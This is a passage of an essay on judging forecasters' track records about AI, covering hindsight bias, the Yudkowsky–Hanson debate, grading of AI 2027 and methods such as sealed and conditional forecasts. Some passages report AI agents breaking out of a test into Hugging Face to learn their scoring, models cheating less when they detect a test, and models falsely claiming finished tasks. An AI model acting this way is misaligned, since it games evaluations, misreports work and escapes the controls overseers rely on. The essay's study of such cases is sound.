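Psychologists call this problem hindsight bias. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated from the passage how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. One group did this without knowing the result. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, so three of them heard something false.

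Students who had heard no result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had heard that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, hearing an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 11 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the odds. Hearing an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won thought it very relevant that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought this much less relevant.

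Trying to ignore the result hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked new students to answer as if they didn't know it, the average difference was still 9 points, and it was about the same when students guessed what uninformed students elsewhere had answered. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, they remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for the events they thought had happened.

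FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat the 1975 research, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderate effect. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so it is probably real, but nobody can say how large it will be in a particular argument.

Misremembering the odds by even a factor of two would have spoiled the Olympiad bet as a test. Without a written record, Christiano might honestly have remembered his 8% as 15%, and Yudkowsky his 16% as 28%.

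People also find reasons not to count their mistakes. Philip Tetlock asked political experts about forecasts that had failed, and many kept their original theory. Some said that the event had almost happened, or that a freak accident had prevented it. Others said that it would still happen later, or that they had erred on the safe side. Any of these explanations can be true, but experts whose forecasts had succeeded were much less inclined to say that they had almost been wrong.

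### Four conditions for a record

In May 2022 a pseudonymous forecaster with predictions on more than 1,100 Metaculus questions accused Yudkowsky of taking credit he hadn't earned. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, says that nobody can predict when, and takes the credit whenever the market falls. According to Jotto999, people who want credit as forecasters need predictions that are:

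- registered before the event
- clear enough that people will agree on whether it happened
- expressed as probabilities or other numbers
- numerous enough to rule out luck and selective choice

The immediate cause was two comments Yudkowsky made about Metaculus. In April, its forecasters brought forward their expected date for a weak form of AGI by about five years. Yudkowsky wrote that a slightly better reasoner spends a lifetime watching others move in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered what a forecast of Metaculus's own forecast three years ahead would show. A month later, DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could handle language and play games, and the date moved forward by about another five years. Yudkowsky said he had not changed his own view in response.

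Yudkowsky defended himself in the comments under Jotto999's post. His April remark had implied that the Metaculus forecast would move again within three years, and it took only a month, so he claimed the remark as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". A reader, Eli Tyre, replied that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten the remark.

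Another reader thought the prediction was too easy because Metaculus dates move so much that most forecasters would have expected a five-year drop at some point in three years. This reader put the chance of such a drop at 80% for a question about general AI. The forecast date on that question later went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and then back to 2038. If Yudkowsky would have given such a drop 95% and others 80%, being right favours him by only 1.2 to 1.

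Slow learning may also explain less of the move in May than Yudkowsky assumed. One forecaster said he had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and games in a single system, as the question required. After Gato combined them, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. He had learned something about what developers would choose to build, and it was reasonable for him not to have known it before.

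Yudkowsky's defenders fairly questioned whether he had claimed a great forecasting record. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said that nothing in the quotations showed such a claim, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued that Yudkowsky had only called one Metaculus estimate wrong, which takes no special skill. Christiano disagreed. He thought Yudkowsky had said many times that he predicted better than other people, and had treated this as a reason to dismiss their arguments.

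The four conditions also exclude some real knowledge. Bensinger passed on a reader's comment that an investor can be right that a share is overpriced without knowing when the price will fall. But the reader added that narrow forecasts are much harder to fake than other kinds. The investor deserves credit for being right, but a stranger has no way to distinguish that investor from the pundit.

### A list of failures

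A month after Jotto999's post, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other informed people. Garfinkel also took the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He listed six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

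Two of the examples from Yudkowsky's record were fairly clear failures. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected revolutionary nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The other examples were more debatable. For instance, Garfinkel thought that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had important gaps and did not justify the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers giving at the time.

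Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a complete survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He later said that he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists some years earlier to learn the history of the field, and had come away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than its reputation. He first meant to argue that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and he picked the examples that came to mind. When he realised that they might be a biased sample, he dropped the claim that they were representative instead of doing a full count. The list therefore shows that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about technology, but not how often.

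Some readers thought it unfair to use opinions from Yudkowsky's youth, especially since his website disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Garfinkel replied that the nanotechnology forecast was an unusual mistake for a young person, because very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. The forecast also closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

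Ngo objected to the whole approach. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often never made a bold claim. Judging people by their worst predictions would reward those who say little. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities, so the first person to take a theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but someone who wants to know whether the risk is 5% or 99% needs reliable probabilities, and Garfinkel's examples bear on whether Yudkowsky gives them.

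Another defender noticed that some critics applied a double standard. These critics dismissed Yudkowsky's informal successes for failing Jotto999's conditions, then used equally informal failures to show that his record was poor. Critics and admirers both have to apply the same rule to his successes and failures. If only formal predictions count, Yudkowsky had almost no record in 2022, good or bad. Counting informal ones makes his early warnings about AI a success and the nanotechnology forecast a failure.

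The commenters' other examples show how easily either side can build a case. One remembered that Yudkowsky had bought shares on March 23, 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year. Another found a public list of bets that showed he had lost two and won none.

The two clearest failures on Garfinkel's list are clear because they include dates. Yudkowsky has since avoided naming years, for the reasons he gave in 2021, so his later statements can't turn out right or wrong as clearly. If his insight is good, this makes it harder for him to show it.

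### The debate that both sides claim

Yudkowsky's best-known claim to have been right concerns his 2008 debate with Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would quickly overtake the rest of the world, a process nicknamed "foom". He told Christiano in 2021 that, judged against later history, he "came off better than Robin Hanson". Neither man had put probabilities on his main claims, so readers had to reread the debate and decide who should have been more surprised by later events.

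Several points favour Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to be able to use Cyc, a hand-built database of everyday knowledge, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing, without Cyc. Hanson also estimated that human-level AI was centuries away, based on asking researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, answered 5%. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind used in her work, and it got nine right.

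Other points favour Hanson. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a small programming team with a few deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then rewrite its own code. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated content. Garfinkel thought Hanson's view fitted the following decade better, although he hadn't foreseen modern machine learning either. Christiano added that AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008.

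| Disputed point | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Whom events seemed to favour by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of AI's abilities | general methods | large amounts of specialised knowledge | Yudkowsky |
| Computing power and data | little needed | much needed | Hanson |
| Who builds advanced AI | one small team | many organisations, gradually | Hanson |
| When it arrives | much sooner than most people thought | in centuries | Yudkowsky |

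The score is two points each, but only because the table weights every point equally. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's 2008 views looked better overall. Garfinkel thought that the main question was whether a small team could cause a sudden, enormous jump, and that Yudkowsky's answer would very probably prove wrong. Garfinkel's question seems the more relevant test of Yudkowsky's present confidence, because Yudkowsky still expects a sudden loss of control. He was right mostly about how important AI would become and how general its methods would be, and many people who now accept both points do not expect extinction.

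A headcount that both sides could check did more to settle one part of the argument, about team size, than several rounds of debate about what Yudkowsky had meant in 2008. A reader called habryka defended the idea of small teams by pointing out that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later another reader, Zack M. Davis, counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he said he had always expected large teams to contribute as well.

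### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Kokotajlo has left a much clearer record. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) says that a reader who missed the date could take the story for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote the story. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published a sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025.

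Alexander's praise is good evidence that the story was useful, but a poor measure of its accuracy. He helped write the sequel and knew how the four years had turned out. A story also contains many details of unequal importance, usually without probabilities, so a generous reader can remember the correct ones and dismiss the wrong ones as unimportant.

The sequel included more numbers and described AI taking over all programming work and advancing to superhuman intelligence during 2027. In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value around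 October, about six months after publication, so by a simple count its value grew at a third of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

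Averaged across categories, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The authors then applied that pace to the rest of the scenario, which had placed the rise to superhuman intelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

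The 65% depends heavily on how AI Futures Project averaged the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. To keep these from dominating, AI Futures Project averaged within each category first. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, the stretched period would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. Averaging by category is defensible, because the number of chips is a weaker indicator of AI's abilities than other measures are, but AI Futures Project chose it already knowing the results.

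Another problem was that the authors incorrectly drew the scenario's chart of how long a programming task AI could complete. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as their model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published chart showed. The lower figure is the fairer grade for what they put on record, since readers in 2025 saw the chart, while the higher one better reflects how well they understood the trend.

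The authors also graded their own predictions, and many of the verbal ones required judgement. They decided that AI agents had struggled to reach a wide public, as predicted. They gave themselves little credit for describing how companies write rules for their models' behaviour, since companies were already writing such rules when the scenario appeared. They were less sure about a prediction that AI products would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it, and a stricter judge might have marked the prediction wrong.

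Even so, this is a far better record than either side has from the 2008 debate. The authors published the whole list, including the failures, so readers can calculate a different average if they prefer. Other forecasters had answered some of the same questions in a survey about 2025. Like *AI 2027*, they overestimated the year-end SWE-bench score, expecting 88% when the real figure was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, whereas *AI 2027* came close for the leading company, which is modest evidence that its authors understood the business better than their peers did.

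### Forecasts that keep moving

The authors' forecasts have moved in both directions. They lengthened during 2025, and by the end of the year Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. A later update shortened the group's forecasts slightly, and another in November 2026 shortened them sharply. All of the November update's authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Earlier, the author who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029.

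The group is therefore close to its original schedule again, less than a year after reporting that events were moving at 65% of the pace. A single figure for pace gives the wrong date if progress later speeds up. The evidence is still mixed. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to that, though METR measured something slightly different. But matching the *AI 2027* schedule also required AI to complete three-week programming tasks 80% of the time by then. In November, the best public models could complete 27-hour tasks only 50% of the time.

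Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but frequent revision makes it easier to remember only the version that turned out best. If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, people will recall the 2025 scenario and the November 2026 update. A fair score would also include the later arrival dates that the same forecasters gave in between.

### A sceptic's yearly list

Marcus also publishes predictions and later reviews them. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would end with seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level, price wars, modest profits, no reliable fix for hallucinations, and no massive advance. In January 2025 he judged that these predictions had held up well.

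Much of what Marcus predicted had come true, and he deserves credit for writing it down in advance. But he gave no probabilities, and "massive" and "modest" are open to interpretation. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, and they did far better at mathematics than GPT-4. Someone impressed by them would call this a massive advance, while Marcus could say that they still made elementary mistakes. Predicting every year that there will be no breakthrough also gives him the easy advantage that Yudkowsky complained about during the search for bets.

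### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

People worried about AI can point to earlier statements that fit what happened. MIRI wrote that AI would look more goal-directed as it got better at long tasks. *AI 2027* said that the training that teaches an AI to write code and use the web would also make it a good hacker. When its authors graded that passage in early 2026, they thought AI was very good at helping human hackers but were unsure how well it could hack alone. None of these statements gave a probability that agents would escape a test and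 attack another company, so they are weaker evidence of foresight than they now seem.

A sceptic can answer that OpenAI had told the agents to hack, and that chasing a test score is a familiar flaw in how developers train AI. On this view, the event is evidence of poor security and only weak evidence about superhuman AI. This is partly convincing, but sceptics who argue it should be able to show that they expected agents to behave like this, and a general belief that AI is unreliable doesn't show that.

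California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Like Fischhoff's students, anyone who decides whether it was foreseeable will already know that it happened. Fischhoff found that learning an outcome changed people's estimates most when the outcome had seemed unlikely. People who would once have dismissed such a break-in may therefore misremember their earlier views the most, and anyone who did foresee it will find that almost everyone else now thinks it was obvious.

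## How could private insight about AI be tested more fairly?

Someone who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face could have proved it with a dated forecast. If they wanted to keep the forecast secret until afterwards, they could have used a standard cryptographic method.

### Sealed predictions

A hash function is a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short code. Ann could use one to seal a prediction:

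1. She writes down her prediction, its probability, the date and the rule for deciding the outcome, and adds a long string of random characters.
2. She runs the text through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a code of 64 characters.
3. She publishes the code somewhere that reliably records the date.
4. Later she publishes the text, and anyone can run it through the same function to check that the codes match.

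Changing one comma in the text would produce a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same code as the first. The random characters stop Bob from hashing a few thousand likely predictions to see which one matches.

Sealed forecasts suit people who want to keep an insight private. A researcher who thought she knew how to build AGI could later prove what she had known without having told anyone how to build it. Sealing also keeps a forecast from influencing the event, since a developer who read it might start working on the task.

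However, sealing makes one kind of cheating very easy. Ann could seal 1,024 texts, one for each possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and later reveal only the one with every answer right. To prevent this, she should number all her sealed texts in one public list, promise to open them all on a fixed date, and accept that any left closed will count as failures. She could still seal extra texts under false names, which is another reason for listeners to choose in advance whom they are testing.

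A fully sealed prediction also can't show that Ann knew more than other forecasters, because they can't give a probability for a question they haven't seen. If the question itself is harmless, she can publish it with her probability and seal only her reasoning. Others can then make their own forecasts, and when the reasoning is unsealed, they can check whether she was right for the reason she had in mind.

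### Why the date should be fixed

Ann would naturally like to collect her credit as soon as the event happens. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that this timing rewards exaggeration, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose Ann sees a 20% chance that an AI will reach some milestone in 2027, a 30% chance that it will do so in 2030, and a 50% chance that it will do neither. If she values a reward in 2027 half as much again as one in 2030, her best report under the Brier score is

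(0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.545.

She should therefore say 54.5% when she believes 50%. The bias is reversed if the event can be ruled out early but happen only late. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence from a real tournament that forecasters respond to this incentive. They concluded that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance of an early date.

Scoring everyone on the same day removes the incentive, because the delay is then the same for every outcome. But organisers can't delay the public praise a forecaster gets for predicting a crisis.

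### Conditional forecasts

In a conditional forecast, Ann and Bob each say how likely a near-term event is, and what probability they will give catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts like these for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 24 people, mostly experts on AI or existential risk, which events would change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eleven concerned experts and eight sceptical superforecasters, who had also taken part in the institute's eight-week debate on AI risk, then judged a selection of the questions. Based on the superforecasters' answers, the questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

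The superforecasters also filled in a tree that combined several events. One branch contains two of them:

- by 2030, a panel of experts thinks that someone could create a virus able to threaten human extinction, and that doing so will become fairly cheap
- by 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people within a year without anyone intending it, and experts judge that the world's response has barely reduced the danger

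On average, the superforecasters initially put the chance of extinction at 0.94% and the chance that both events would happen at 2.82%. If both happened, their estimate of extinction risk would rise to 6.21%. That possibility accounts for 0.0282 × 6.21, or 0.175 percentage points, of the original 0.94. The remaining 0.765 points come from the other 97.18% of possibilities, so if the two events don't both happen, the estimate should fall to 0.765/0.9718, or about 0.79%.

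Organisers can score the near-term half of such a forecast in the usual way, but not the probability of extinction. They can instead check whether people change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying participants again once the 2030 questions resolve.

It is better to hold individuals to their own trees than to rely on group averages. One question was whether, by 2030, a leading developer's AI would deceive people in one of several specified ways. The superforecasters' average probability was 32%, and on average they said such deception would multiply their estimate of the risk by 3.2. No single person could consistently hold both views, because 0.32 × 3.2 is more than 1, so the risk without the deception would have to be negative.

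The experts gave the same event a 66% chance, so if it happened, the result would favour them by about 2 to 1. It has arguably happened already, because it only requires a leading developer to report publicly that its own model behaved deceptively, and Anthropic has reported models falsely claiming to have finished a task. But the experts expected the event to multiply the risk of extinction by only 1.1, so even they did not consider it strong evidence about that risk.

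In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* summary, experts thought extinction would be much more likely after certain warning signs than without them. One reader objected that a frightening incident might lead governments to act, which would make extinction less likely. A forecast of extinction therefore mixes what the incident reveals about AI with how people respond to it, much as bets on a moratorium mix a forecast of the policy with the chance of surviving it. Questions about the AI's behaviour or goals are a cleaner test of an insight about AI itself.

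Shared questions can also miss the disagreement. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often see the world differently, and suggests filling in another person's model with one's own probabilities. This seems especially useful for private insight, because the person who has it can choose the events she thinks matter, and sceptics can still assign them probabilities. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone do this for four of the institute's questions.

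### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions that nobody can resolve in time. Organisers divide forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict their answer is to look for the true one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends it for questions about existential risk.

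Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this method on 1,284 people recruited online, who made forecasts a few weeks ahead on ten questions, covering topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers promised one group prizes for accuracy, another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third prizes drawn at random. Median scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for random prizes. Rewarding people for matching the superforecasters therefore worked almost as well as rewarding accuracy, although it did slightly worse on a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates.

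Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this differed slightly from the proposed method, because participants predicted the answers of a panel of proven experts rather than those of a group like their own. They could reasonably assume that the panel would be close to the truth. People concerned about AI catastrophe do not have the same confidence in the superforecasters' answers on that subject.

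In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, the one forecast that could be checked against events was too low. In August 2020, their median forecast was 280,000 deaths that year, and the actual figure was almost 379,000.

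The main objection is that reciprocal scoring rewards conformity. Lehmann describes a game in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, if Ann gives catastrophe a 60% chance but expects the other group's median to be 5%, she will earn most by saying 5%. In the second study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered a question about this told Karger and colleagues that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were small.

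Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that reciprocal scoring encourages teams to ignore "secret knowledge". The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an article but not for an insight that takes years of training. If each person has a 0.1% chance of reaching the insight, there is a 95% chance that nobody in the group does. Reciprocal scoring therefore fails as a direct test of private insight, because it rewards people for hiding that insight.

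A bet on other people's forecasts is more useful with a delay. Astral Codex Ten discusses a reader's suggestion to bet on the probability a prediction market will give, five years from now, to a distant event. If Ann's insight is sound and evidence for it becomes public by then, other people should move toward her view, and she can earn credit for predicting the move. The institute's debate on AI risk included a similar question, whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. But this kind of bet can't reward an insight that stays private, and it would also reward someone for correctly predicting that a mistaken view would become popular.

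### Lists with a low and a high bar

A forecaster can also describe an easy and a hard version of each achievement, and give a probability for both. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of transformative AI Yudkowsky had attacked in 2021, published a list of this kind for 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence, and the Effective Altruism Forum reposted it. In each of five areas she named a task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about 20%. She checked the list on August 13, with these results from Planned Obsolescence (2026):

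| Area | Low bar (80%) | Status in August | High bar (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | met | play *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player | not met |
| Organising | plan a child's birthday party | unclear | plan a wedding for 100 guests | not met |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute film | close | make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | not met |
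| Designing games | make a simple two-hour story game | probably met | make a ten-hour game as good as a named favourite | not met |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | met | write a paper fit for a top journal | ambiguous |

Cotra thought AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. The paired bars make this easier to see than a single list would, because the low bars show whether she was too optimistic and the high bars show whether she was too cautious. In hindsight, she thought she had set the two video bars too close together.

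The list also shows how a forecast's wording can change over time. In January the high bar for games was a win rate comparable to a top player's. The version quoted in August compared AI with a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is probably an easier standard. AI had met neither version, so the change didn't affect the result, but someone else could have used such a change to claim success. A sealed or archived copy of the original forecast settles any argument about its wording.

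Cotra graded the list herself, with help from two AI models whose grades differed on the birthday party. Some criteria also depend on her taste. The mathematics result was ambiguous because of the wording. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but critics doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper. An outside judge would have made the result more convincing, though not necessarily clearer.

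The list can test Cotra's insight only if her probabilities are compared with a rival's. People she respects had told her in January that she was somewhat too bullish, so her forecasts were probably not common opinion, but that isn't enough to calculate how much credit she deserves. If Bob had given each low bar 50%, against her 80%, and AI met four of the five, the results would favour her forecasts by 0.8⁴ × 0.2/0.5⁵, or about 2.6 to 1, if the tasks were independent. She also hadn't said beforehand what early success would change, and in August she was still working out what it meant for her larger forecasts. In January, those had included a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance of permanently losing control of AI.

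### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects outside AI. Only about a third reported that anyone had changed their beliefs. Many of the others said the answer was complicated, for example because they had learned that each side's theory held under different conditions.

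Even that share may give too favourable a picture, because nobody from an abandoned project replied. No scholar said that the results had favoured their opponent more, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their mind enough. People evidently find it hard to agree on how much a result should change their minds once they have seen it, which is a good reason to write that down before the test. The scholars also recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, and a written agreement that works "almost as a contract". One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favouring either side.

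### A protocol for one insight about alignment

Suppose Ann says she can see, but can't fully explain, that today's training teaches AI models to behave well when they notice a test without making them honest in general. Bob thinks any such problem is a passing fault that developers will fix. They could test this with an experiment like peralice's, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

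Ann and Bob agree on this question: will a line of this kind at least halve the rate of cheating in two or more of the newest flagship models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released by September 30, 2027? Each model attempts 1,000 tasks that allow cheating, once with the line and once without it. If a model cheats on fewer than 5% of the tasks without the line, it counts as not showing the effect.

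The British government's AI Security Institute runs the tests, if it agrees to. The testers remove the line from the transcripts so that Carla, a researcher whom Ann and Bob both trust, can't tell the two versions apart. She then judges which transcripts show cheating. On January 31, 2028, she announces the answer, or declares the question void if the institute has not tested all three models.

Ann and Bob also give their probabilities for the larger claim that today's training methods would give superhuman AI dangerous goals. They publish all these numbers before the tests begin:

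| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 70% | 25% |
| Probability of the larger claim now | 80% | 10% |
| Promised probability after a yes | 85% | 16% |
| Promised probability after a no | 68% | 8% |

The promises are consistent, since Ann's average is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 68, or about 80, and Bob's is 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 8 = 10. Ann's figures must already allow for models that recognise the test even without the added line, and for trouble that starts only in more powerful systems, so she can't use either possibility afterwards as a reason to ignore a no.

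A yes would favour Ann as a forecaster by 2.8 to 1 (0.70/0.25), and a no would favour Bob by 2.5 to 1 (0.75/0.30). They would still be 69 points apart on the larger claim after a yes, and 60 points apart after a no. On average, it would take about seven independent questions with this much disagreement to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1. They could repeat the test on later models, but the results would be related, so they would provide less evidence than independent questions.

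Before the tests, Ann writes down everything she can explain about her view, and ten other forecasters read it and give their own probabilities. Only a comparison with these readers tests her private insight, because they already have her public argument, and a correct forecast alone could have come from the part she can explain. If Ann says 70% and the readers' median is 40%, a yes favours her over them by 0.70/0.40, or 1.75 to 1, and a no favours them by 2 to 1. If their median is also 70%, the question can't test whether she knows anything more.
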